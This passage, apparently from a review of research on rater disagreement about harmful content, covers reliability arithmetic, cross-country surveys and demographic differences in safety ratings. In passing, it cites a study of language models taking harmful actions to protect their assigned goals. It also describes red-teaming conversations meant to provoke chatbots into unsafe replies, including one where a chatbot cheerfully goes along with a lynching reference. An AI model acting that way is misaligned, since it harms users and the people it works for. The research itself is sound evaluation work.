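In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) applied best-worst scaling to 6,000 Reddit comments, deliberately including many with very negative or agitated words. They had 725 crowd workers in the United States pick the most and least offensive comment in sets of four. Split-half reliability was 0.88, or 0.86 using ranks.

Hada and colleagues rejected ordinary agreement statistics for this task because raters should split between two comments that are about equally offensive, and that split gives the comments similar scores. This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as an error, but without those statistics readers can't tell how often two raters chose differently. The split-half figures may also be slightly too high, because both halves used the same sets of four comments. A comment that happened to appear with milder ones would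 score high in both halves.

Jigsaw, a Google team that builds moderation tools, ran a public competition in 2021–22 on ranking the severity of toxic comments. Expert raters saw pairs of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and marked the more toxic one, each according to their own idea of toxicity. Contestants scored about 14,000 comments, and Jigsaw measured how often their scores ordered a pair the same way a rater had, across several hundred thousand rater choices.

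Raters sometimes chose differently on the same pair. Neither Jigsaw's description nor *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), which tests several models on the data, gives the rate of disagreement, but the winning entry's score puts an upper limit on it. That entry matched 81.39 per cent of the raters' choices. No set of scores can do better than match the majority on every pair, so at least 81 per cent of choices agreed with the majority. Two raters given the same pair would therefore agree at least about 70 per cent of the time (0.814² + 0.186²), compared with 50 per cent if both chose at random. The true figure could be much higher, because the winning entry will not have matched the majority on every pair.

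The rate of disagreement would also depend on how many pairs of similar severity the organisers included. Jigsaw observes that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic, and agree much more when one is obviously worse. Raters who have to choose must pick one even when both comments seem harmless, so part of the resulting ranking is noise.

Comparison studies of harm in AI replies are rarer. CAPSafe's check of hazard pairs was small and avoided pairs of similar severity. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports far more judgments. Seventeen pairs of graduate students ranked the replies of three small language models to 984 prompts, from 1 for the least harmful to 3 for the most, and gave a 0 to any reply that was not harmful. They found harmful content in 49 to 61 per cent of replies, depending on the model.

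Each pair of students agreed on one joint answer, so agreement between individuals cannot be calculated. As a check, two of the researchers ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts. Their rankings scored 0.66 against the students' on rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings. This figure is hard to interpret because Atil and colleagues do not report what random rankings would score. The average would be 0.67 if all three replies were ranked and every position counted equally, but the students left harmless replies unranked, which changes that average.

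### Reliable averages from raters who disagree

The split-half reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.98 are much higher than most of the agreement figures for severity grades, but they answer a different question. They describe how well the average of one group of raters matches the average of another. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, connects this to agreement between individuals:

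R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between two raters' grades for the same items, and R is the reliability of the average of k raters' grades.

Averaging over raters follows the same arithmetic as averaging over prompts in the DisaBench categories. If r is 0.30, averaging ten raters cuts the part of the variance that is specific to each rater from 70 per cent to 7 per cent of the original variance. The shared part is then 30 out of 37, or 0.81, of the variance in the average.

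| Single-rater reliability | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Averaging raters' grades does not reduce the disagreement between individual raters. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the averages of two 20-person panels would correlate at 0.90, but the grades of two individuals from those panels would still correlate at 0.30. A new rater's grades would correlate with one panel's average at only about 0.52, so even a model that predicted that average perfectly would often be wrong about what a particular person thinks.

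When agreement is low, even the average of five raters is not very reliable. In Insta-CTSR, alpha for severity was 0.19 among Instagram comments that most raters considered bullying. If this is roughly the reliability of one rater, the formula gives a reliability of 0.54 for the average of five, and it would take about 17 raters to reach 0.80. For the imagined harms in *FARSIGHT*, where agreement was 0.09, it would take about 40.

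The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the reliability of a single judgment from that of an average. Each half of the Ruddit data had about 24 judgments per comment, and the averages from the two halves correlated at 0.88. This implies a reliability of about 0.24 for a single judgment. The figure is low partly because one best-worst answer gives little information about a comment, especially if the rater picks it as neither extreme. Still, a split-half reliability of 0.88 does not require strong agreement between individuals.

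The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, measure the same thing and make independent errors. Their errors are not independent if most of them miss the same sarcastic joke or misread the same slang. Adding raters would then make the average more stable but not more accurate, and a split-half test would not detect the problem because both halves would contain the same mistake.

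Averaging also does not remove differences between groups. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters are from a group whose average grade for a comment is 2, and 30 per cent are from a group whose average is 4. As the panel grows, the overall average settles at 2.6, a grade that neither group would choose. Split-half reliability can still be high, since random halves of a large panel contain nearly the same mix of raters. If the groups were equal in size, the average would be 3.0, and a filter with its cut-off at 3 would flag the comment, which it would pass under the original mix.

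Comparisons hide some of these differences. If one group grades every comment a level higher than another group does, the answers don't show it, just as they don't show an individual rater's strictness. If the groups rank the comments differently, the scores blend the two rankings in proportion to the number of raters from each group.

### Outrage and dollar awards

The best-known evidence that people can agree on a ranking without sharing an absolute scale comes from research on punitive damages, which US juries can make a defendant pay as punishment on top of compensation. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but gave much more erratic dollar amounts.

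*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for a legal audience. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person read ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury, and the researchers varied the size of the company and the severity of some injuries to make 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the conduct was from 0 to 6, another rated how much to punish the company, also from 0 to 6, and a third chose a sum in dollars.

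The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version and taking the median. They repeated this with a new draw and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.

| Answer | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large company, the median simulated award was $2 million, but 95 per cent of the awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

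Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point, such as a sound that raters are told to call 5 and judge other sounds against. Without one, each person invents a unit. If one person gives a sound 200 and another gives it 10, they may give a louder sound 500 and 25. They agree on the order, and even that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ twentyfold. Dollar awards have the same problem, because the scale has no upper limit and jurors aren't told how much outrage a million dollars represents.

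Agreement on outrage is high partly because of averaging. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to means, not medians, but it can roughly estimate how well individuals agree. A correlation of 0.87 between juries of 12 implies about 0.36 between single jurors, which is similar to many of the figures for harm ratings. Starting from the same 0.87, the formula predicts 0.94 for juries of 30, close to the actual 0.95. For dollar awards, it predicts 0.64, but the actual figure was 0.80, perhaps because medians limit the influence of a few enormous sums.

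Averages also correlated closely across social groups, at 0.97 between men and women for the severity of punishment. But women graded the conduct 0.52 points higher for outrage and 0.37 points higher for punishment. A larger sample would measure this difference more precisely without shrinking it. If a rule punished companies whose average outrage grade passed a fixed point, an all-female jury would punish more companies than an all-male jury, although both would rank them in nearly the same order.

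The experiment is limited evidence about harm in general because all its cases concerned injured customers. Sunstein and colleagues caution that people may agree less about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill, paid for the study. The simulated juries did not deliberate. Harvard Law School's *Punitive damages how juries decide* describes later experiments with more than 600 mock juries. These juries again tended to agree in their moral judgments but made unpredictable awards.

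### From an order to a cut-off

Comparisons cannot supply a cut-off because each comment's score depends on the other comments in the sample. Every best-worst answer adds one "most severe" choice and one "least severe" choice, so if all comments appear equally often, their average score is always zero, whether they come from a gardening forum or a collection of death threats. Comments with scores near zero in Ruddit are mostly neutral only because of the mix of comments in that dataset. If Hada and colleagues had selected only abusive comments, some of those would have had a score of zero too. The researchers suggest that different applications could use different cut-offs on their scores, but the scores don't show which one to use.

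Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 231 comparisons between harmful outcomes, with a language model as the judge, and explains that adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. The researchers centre the scale on zero for convenience. A positive score therefore means that an outcome is worse than the average of the outcomes they chose to include, but it doesn't show whether the outcome is acceptable.

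Someone therefore has to convert the ranking into an action, and the simulated juries became erratic at this step. A juror who knows that one company behaved worse than another still has to decide how many dollars the difference is worth, just as a rater who knows that one comment is worse than another still has to decide whether either is bad enough to remove. Few people could say whether a comment with a best-worst score of 0.31 should be removed. But people may agree more about removing comments than about dollar amounts, because choosing whether to remove a comment is simpler than naming a sum with no upper limit.

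Sunstein and colleagues propose that juries grade punishment on the bounded scale and that a formula fixed in advance convert the grade into dollars. In their data, the punishment grades of a simulated 12-person jury predicted the whole sample's median dollar award slightly better (a correlation of 0.77) than the jury's own dollar awards did (0.69). Someone still has to choose the formula, and they discuss basing it on the views of either the population or experts. A filter operator faces the same choice over whose judgment should set the cut-off.

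Some comparison tasks collect an absolute judgment along with the order. Atil and colleagues' students could give a harmless reply a 0. Without that option, a ranking of three harmless replies would look the same as a ranking of three dangerous ones. The "both are bad" button on sites where people compare two AI answers also records an absolute judgment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which concerns the quality of answers and not harm, found that 17 per cent of votes were "both are bad". The share rose over time, and after accounting for changes in the prompts, models and interface, the paper attributes the remaining rise to higher standards. The point at which people call an answer bad can therefore shift even if they still rank the answers in the same order.

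Researchers can also keep the ratings and estimate each rater's strictness instead of removing it through comparison. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), each crowd worker labelled 26 comments, six of them from a reference set. A faceted Rasch model treats a rating as the combined result of the comment's position, the difficulty of the question and the rater's strictness, and estimates all three using the comments that raters have in common. The levels on the paper's scale also have descriptions, including dehumanisation, support for violence and support for genocide. Raters can debate a filter cut-off more easily when it is described as dehumanisation than when it is only a number such as 0.31.

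If an operator already has a reliable order, it can look for a cut-off by asking a sample of people whether they would remove comments taken from several points along that order. The point where the majority changes from keep to remove is a possible cut-off, although another panel might place it elsewhere.

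## Surveys across countries and social groups

A panel's cut-off may reflect its members' country or social group. Two groups could rank harms in different orders, or agree on the order but differ in how strictly they grade. Most surveys that compare groups measure order or strictness, and few ask people what content they would remove.

### Eight countries and 66 kinds of content

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, with a little over 200 from each country. They took 66 kinds of harmful content from the written rules of social media platforms, ranging from "engagement abuse" (clickbait) to child exploitation imagery. Each participant read short descriptions of 33 kinds, chosen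 at random, and imagined coming across such content on Facebook. One description was of a post that says people from a certain country are insects.

For each description, participants named a fine for the person who posted the content, named a sum that Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content, and graded how upsetting it was on five levels. The two sums had no upper limit, and one participant entered a fine of 10 to the power of 17, so Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5 per cent of the sums. They then rescaled each participant's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. Finally, they averaged the two sums to get a severity score for each kind of content in each country.

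The countries ranked the 66 kinds of harm similarly but never identically. Correlations between pairs of countries averaged about 0.76, ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. If these are Spearman correlations, two countries would put two randomly chosen kinds of harm in the same order roughly 73 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Jiang and colleagues describe "a lot more disagreement than agreement between countries", which seems too strong for correlations of this size.

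They also sort the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. The clusters are weak. The Philippines correlates with the United States at 0.84, higher than the 0.81 between Vietnam and Indonesia. The silhouette score was only 0.13, on a scale where scores near 1 indicate well-separated clusters and scores near 0 indicate overlapping ones.

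Countries agreed most about the two ends of the list. All eight put clickbait last or second to last, and content that harms children and other vulnerable people generally ranked high. They disagreed more about the middle. The rank of marijuana sales varied most, with a standard deviation of 15.6 places between countries. The highest and lowest ranks were 45 places apart for both the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury. For 18 kinds of content, the gap was at least 33 places, half the list. The ranks of whole topics also varied. The median rank of violent content was 23 in the United States and 46 in the Philippines, and that of sexual content was 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam.

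Arithmetic partly explains this pattern, as it did for average grades on a scale. A kind of content can rank near the top overall only if most countries rank it near the top.

Scores in the middle of the ranking are also close together, so small errors change the order. On the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the US scores, neighbouring kinds of content there differ by about 2,200 points out of 550,000. Each kind received about 100 ratings per country. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 100,000, the average would have a standard error of 10,000. Chance could then easily move a kind of content four or five places, but not 45.

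The survey covered 66 descriptions of content rather than real posts. People in two countries may agree that hate speech is grave but disagree about whether a particular post is hate speech. The DisaBench raters ranked categories of harm almost identically but agreed much less about individual prompts, so agreement on the descriptions does not guarantee agreement on the borderline posts a filter has to sort. The descriptions also came from rules written mainly in the United States, which Jiang and colleagues warn may miss harms that people elsewhere experience.

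### Open-ended sums and five levels

In every country, severity rose faster towards the top of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues fitted the curve

y = A × e^(kx)

where y is the severity score and x is the position in the ranking, from 1 for the mildest kind to 66 for the gravest. The growth rate k ran from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam. In the United States it was 0.029, so each step up the ranking raised severity by about 3 per cent.

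The curve fits well overall but poorly at the extremes. For the United States, it implies that the gravest kind of content was between six and seven times as severe as the mildest, but the actual ratio was nearly 15. The curve's shape also depends on which kinds of content the survey includes, because x is only a position in a list. Adding twenty more kinds of serious crime would spread the steep part over more positions and flatten it.

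The five-level question gave a much smaller range. US participants rated child exploitation imagery 4.68 on average and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a scale with a fixed top understates the gravest harms. A rater who has already given one item the highest level cannot mark another as worse.

The two ratios are not a fair measure of it, though, because a ratio on a five-level scale depends on how the researcher numbers the levels. If they ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would give 3.68 and 1.48, a ratio of about 2.5. The question also asked how upsetting the content was, and people may want to punish a fraud heavily without being upset by it.

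Rescaling distorts the ratio on the open scale in the other direction. Suppose a participant's lowest fine is $100, for clickbait, and the highest is $1,000, for child exploitation imagery. The participant treats the imagery as ten times as bad as clickbait, but rescaling changes the clickbait fine to 0 and makes the ratio infinite. Across many participants, this pulls the average score for the mildest content towards zero and inflates the ratio. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a platform could use their method to work out how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery, but rescaled scores can't support that calculation.

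Rescaling also removes differences in strictness, so someone whose fines run from $1 to $50 gets almost the same scores as someone whose fines run from $1,000 to $50,000. This solves the problem that made punitive damages so erratic, but researchers can no longer tell from the scores whether participants in one country grade more strictly than those in another. Rescaling discards a possible cut-off as well. A fine of zero meant that the participant saw no harm in the content, but rescaling turns every participant's lowest fine into zero, whatever it was. Jiang and colleagues published the raw answers, so other researchers could still count the original fines of zero.

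### Averages and the consensus about crime

Criminologists argued about such averages decades earlier. Rossi, Waite, Bose and Berk (1974), in *The Seriousness of Crimes*, had adults in Baltimore rate 140 crimes on a nine-level scale. The average ratings of different social groups correlated closely, which the researchers took as evidence of shared norms. In 1982, the sociologist Miethe asked whether the method had produced the consensus, since group averages hide disagreement between individuals. Miethe returned to the Baltimore sample in a later article.

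Suppose the ratings of two individuals correlate at only 0.20, and two social groups share the same underlying ranking. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of 100 people from each group will correlate at 0.96. A correlation that high is good evidence that the groups rank crimes similarly, which was still an open question in 1974, but it is not good evidence that any two residents of Baltimore would agree.

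In a later national survey, different groups of Americans broadly agreed on the relative severity of crimes, but Black respondents generally gave lower scores than White respondents.

The same arithmetic applies to the eight-country survey. With about 100 ratings per kind of content, even a single-rater reliability of 0.10 would give averages with a reliability of 0.92. If the countries shared one underlying ranking, their averages would then correlate at about 0.92, but the average correlation was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.63. Sampling error therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, unless single-rater reliability was even lower than 0.10. Checking how well two halves of one country's sample agreed would settle the question, but Jiang and colleagues do not report this.

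### Differences between and within social groups

Several datasets record raters' demographics, so researchers can compare disagreement between groups with disagreement within them. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, DIVE, built from 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The team recruited roughly equal numbers of raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 raters remained, and raters from 20 to 30 of the groups saw each image. They graded how harmful they found it, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from "not at all" to "completely" harmful.

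Overall agreement was 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided an earlier panel of trained raters, so raters would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

Group differences were real but modest. Rastogi and colleagues express them as the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher grade than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
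|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

If grades followed a bell curve, a chance of 0.57 would mean a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. All three differences were smaller for the question about other people, as expected if raters from different groups have similar ideas of what the public finds harmful.

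Raters from the same group still disagreed a great deal. For DIVE, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.26 among Black raters and 0.23 between Black raters and everyone else. The corresponding figures for White raters were 0.27 and 0.25. Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another almost 40 per cent more than with other raters, the largest such difference that Rastogi and colleagues report. But a filter operator who knew only a rater's ethnicity could predict very little about how that rater would grade a given image.

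Modest differences can still change decisions near a cut-off. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing a panel of five ratings for each image from one group and a second panel of five from everyone else. A panel flagged the image if its average rating exceeded a cut-off. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the images that one panel flagged and the other did not in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters did not, or about 5 to 6 per cent. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images that men did not in each of the three types of harm, and also flagged most of the images that men flagged. This pattern is consistent with women being stricter than men but ranking the images in much the same order.

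For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, and all 104 US raters who passed the quality checks rated every one, so differences between groups cannot come from having seen different material. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about possible problems, and a single "yes" was enough to label the conversation unsafe. Only in-house experts graded severity, from benign to extreme.

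The experts' safety labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of the 350 conversations. In 30 per cent, the expert chose unsafe and the crowd safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse. If experts and crowd had ranked the conversations in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, all the disagreements would have gone one way. A difference in cut-off could therefore explain most of the gap, but the two groups must also have ranked some conversations differently.

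The group with the most internal agreement differed by statistic. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Both results can hold if White raters' answers clustered more heavily on one option.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters. They begin with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70 per cent found it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of 25 White raters. The researchers picked this example as an illustration. The groups are also small, so the 95 per cent interval for the 34-point gap is wide, from about 7 to 60 points.

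Across all the conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender alone had much clear effect, but combinations of the two had stronger effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. An average for all women, or for all Asian raters, would hide both effects. The paper is less clear about age. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

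Homan and colleagues also used the conversations whose severity experts had graded to test whether raters differed in their response to severity. Letting the effect of severity vary by rater improved their measure of predictive fit by 39 points, while letting ethnicity interact with gender, age, education and severity improved it by only 6. Raters therefore differed in how strongly they responded to more severe content, and these demographic characteristics mostly did not account for the differences.

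### Cultural zones

Many of these datasets cover only one or two countries, so researchers can easily mistake differences in culture for differences in ethnicity or age. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined whether knowing a rater's country improves predictions based on age, gender and ethnicity. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight safety datasets with the necessary information, including DIVE, the two-country part of DICES and the eight-country survey.

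They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes: from traditional to secular values, and from survival to self-expression values. The zones follow values and history more than geography, so the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone.

Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets. The two exceptions were DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and a dataset with 97 per cent of its raters in a single zone. Averaged over all eight datasets, adding the zone reduced the variance between raters by 4.6 per cent. This variance measures differences in strictness, meaning how high or low a rater's answers are overall, so most of these differences were between people in the same zone. The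 model shifts all the ratings from a zone up or down by the same amount, so it does not test whether zones rank items in different orders.

Saakyan and colleagues then estimated how often a panel with no raters from a particular culture would miss items that people from that culture find unsafe. They divided the map into four quadrants and looked for "culturally sensitive" items, which a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One example is a comment that asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

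About 10 per cent of items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive by this definition, but only two of the 66 kinds of content in the eight-country survey were. The estimate depends heavily on the cut-offs. In most cases Saakyan and colleagues counted any grade above the lowest as unsafe. That rule would have classed everything in the eight-country survey as unsafe, so they used a higher cut-off there. They also counted an item as culturally sensitive if the pattern was merely more likely than not. When they required a probability of 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3 per cent.

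Chance produces some of these items too. Suppose two quadrants each supply five raters, and every rater has an even chance of calling an item unsafe. The procedure would label about 30 per cent of such items culturally sensitive, even though the quadrants do not differ. Few items divide people that evenly, so chance has a smaller effect on the overall rate, but 10 per cent is probably still an overestimate of how often cultures really differ in this way.

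### How groups respond to rising severity

A strict group and a lenient group may both give higher severity grades as content gets worse. Mishra and colleagues tried to measure this response separately from strictness. Nobody can observe the true severity of an image, so they compared each group's grades with a reference that sorts images into safe and unsafe. One version came from trained raters who followed written guidelines, and the other from everyone in the crowd outside the group being tested.

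Their first measure, monotonic precision area, captures whether a higher grade reliably means a worse item. For each grade, they calculate the share of items that are unsafe according to the reference, which should rise with the grade. In an invented example, two raters grade many images from 0 to 4.

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
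| Rater E, share unsafe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Rater F, share unsafe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

To calculate the area, they compare the share at each level with the highest share reached up to each lower level, and add up the differences. For rater E, grade 2 contributes (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.5. The sum over all levels is 4.0. Dividing it by 6, the largest possible sum on five levels, gives 0.67. Rater F separates the lowest and highest grades just as well, but F's grades 1, 2 and 3 mean almost the same thing, so F's area is smaller.

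Weighted recall area captures whether a rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

Σ P(grade = s | unsafe) × P(grade < s | safe)

The sum, taken over the levels s, equals the probability that the rater gives a random unsafe item a strictly higher grade than a random safe one. Ties add nothing to it, so a rater who uses only two levels will tend to score lower than one who uses five, even if the two-level rater never grades a safe item above an unsafe one.

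In DIVE, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area when trained raters were the reference, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When the crowd was the reference, Black groups were lowest on both measures. The groups' grades were the same in both analyses, so the different results came from the change of reference.

A low score therefore means that a group's view of which images are worse differs from the reference, not that the group is insensitive to harm. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgment does. Their results for bias fit this explanation, because Black and Latinx raters matched the trained raters best on the bias images.

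The reference is itself uncertain, because on average about four of the five trained raters agreed on an image. Each of the 30 narrow groups also gave little more than one rating per image, so a group's scores mix the grades of different people. Differences in strictness between those people can make the group look less responsive than its members are. Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to the 107,620-comment toxicity survey, where scores varied with religion, sexuality and age.

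They recommend choosing the most responsive raters from every group when collecting data, and warn against using the measures to exclude whole groups. But choosing the raters in each group who best match a reference tends to remove those who disagree with it, even those who disagree consistently and for considered reasons.

### What traits and prompts explain

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the variation in ratings a detailed list of personal traits can explain. In the study, 100 people in the United States graded the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle was set at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, and raters placed everything else according to their own values. They also answered questions about their background, moral views, empathy and experience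 of online abuse.

A language model wrote the prompts in series, each rising in eleven steps from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts, 64 per cent of them from the three middle steps. Raters' grades had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the intended step. Raters disagreed more about prompts from the middle and upper-middle steps than about the mildest ones.

Li and colleagues fitted regression models to see what predicted the grades.

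| Predictors | Variance in grades explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their interactions | 6.9% |
| Prompt features, such as harm to children or self-harm | 27.3% |

Prompts about direct and physical dangers received higher grades than prompts about psychological or social harm. Raters who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often tended to give higher grades, while men, more educated raters and more liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Some traits also changed the effect of others. For example, political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity. A model that combined traits, prompt features and interactions between the two still explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in grades.

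The remaining 70 per cent is not all noise. A rater's grade for a prompt can be broken down as

grade = overall average + prompt + strictness + personal reaction + error

where the personal reaction is how that rater feels about that prompt in particular, beyond the rater's general strictness and the prompt's average harmfulness. Each of the first three differences from the average can leave something unexplained. Prompt features are only a summary, and when Li and colleagues replaced them with a language model's internal representation of the text, the share explained rose from 27 to 39 per cent. Survey questions also capture only part of why some people are stricter than others.

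Personal reactions are even harder to capture. Suppose a rater's brother died of an overdose, and the rater always gives prompts about drug doses a 90. The survey has no question about this, so the regression cannot explain the high grades, even though the rater would give them again tomorrow. Accidentally moving the slider from 40 to 90 would look the same in the data. Because the raters graded each prompt only once, a regression on their traits cannot separate lasting reactions from error. A later re-analysis of the same ratings addresses this problem by checking whether each rater's grades are consistent with one another.

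The percentages also depend on which prompts were chosen. If the set had included more plainly harmless and plainly harmful prompts, the prompts would have explained more of the variance and the traits less, even with the same raters.

### Predicting one rater's grades

Predicting grades for new prompts is another way to look for lasting personal patterns, because a model cannot learn random error. Li and colleagues split the prompts into 100 for fitting and 50 for testing. They fitted each model either to one rater's grades or to the average grades of all the raters. In the simplest method, they gave a language model the 100 graded prompts before it made its predictions. In another, a model first wrote a "value profile" summarising the rater's beliefs.

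| Model and method | Average error, fitted to averages | Average error, fitted to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown examples | 25.6 points | 19.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, shown examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, value profile | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Random guessing missed by 38.6 points, and GPT-4.1 with no examples missed by 26.3. When the two GPT models saw examples, fitting to the individual reduced their error by about 6 points. Value profiles helped less, so a written summary of someone's beliefs seems to lose information that the grades contain.

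The paper labels the errors in the middle column "aggregated", but Li and colleagues calculated them against each individual's grades and then averaged over raters, rather than comparing the predictions with the average grades. Suppose five raters give a prompt 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. A model that predicts the average of 50 still has an error of 16 points by this method. An error of 25 points is therefore compatible with good predictions of the average. Average grades barely helped GPT-4.1, perhaps because it was already close to the lowest error possible by this method.

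The gain from individual fitting is good evidence that some of the disagreement is stable, since what the models learned from one set of prompts carried over to another. But it does not show that people rank prompts differently, because a model could achieve much of the gain just by learning that some raters give higher grades overall than others. Li and colleagues do not report a baseline that adjusts only for strictness, so the size of any further gain is unknown.

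WildGuard, a guard model, did worse than the general models. Its error was 36.4 points when Li and colleagues used its probability that a prompt was harmful, and 40.3 points, slightly worse than random guessing, when they used its safe-or-unsafe label. A label can only convert to 0 or 100, so it is off by 50 whenever a rater chooses the middle of the scale. The comparison is also unfair because WildGuard's developers trained it to judge whether a prompt is harmful, while the raters graded how harmful it was.

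## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

The PluriHarms predictions suggest that some disagreement about harm persists across prompts. This may reflect different values or an uncorrected misunderstanding. The cause matters because developers can retrain careless raters and rewrite unclear instructions, but neither step settles a dispute about values.

### Sources of disagreement

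Raters can disagree for at least six reasons. The table applies them to the comment "Someone should run her out of town", which three raters graded 2 and the other two graded 4 and 5.

| Source | How it could produce different grades | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | A rater meant to click 2 and clicked 5 | The rater gives another grade on a second occasion |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't say whether to grade the wording or its likely effect | Grades converge after the developer rewrites the guidelines |
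| Missing context | Only one rater knows that somebody broke the councillor's windows last week | Grades converge once every rater knows it |
| Different readings | Some raters see a figure of speech, others a call to harass her | Raters explain the comment differently in writing |
| Different strictness | Two raters rank comments alike, but one uses higher levels | The same rater gives higher grades to most comments |
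| Different values | Some raters think politicians must put up with hostile language, others that it drives people out of public life | Raters with the same context and reading still differ, and give different reasons |

These observations narrow down the cause of disagreement but don't prove it. Detailed guidelines can make grades converge because they clear up a misunderstanding or because raters are following instructions to set their own views aside. Agreement rose after the *HarmPot* team revised its guidelines, which fits both explanations. Similarly, a rater who gives high grades may care more about harm or may only use the numbers differently.

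Some disagreement between groups is unlikely to be due to chance. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared how often raters from different English-speaking countries gave posts the same label with how often raters did so when shuffled into random groups 100,000 times. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups. If the random results follow a bell curve, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 shuffles. But this doesn't show that the countries differ in values, because people in different countries may also understand the same slang differently.

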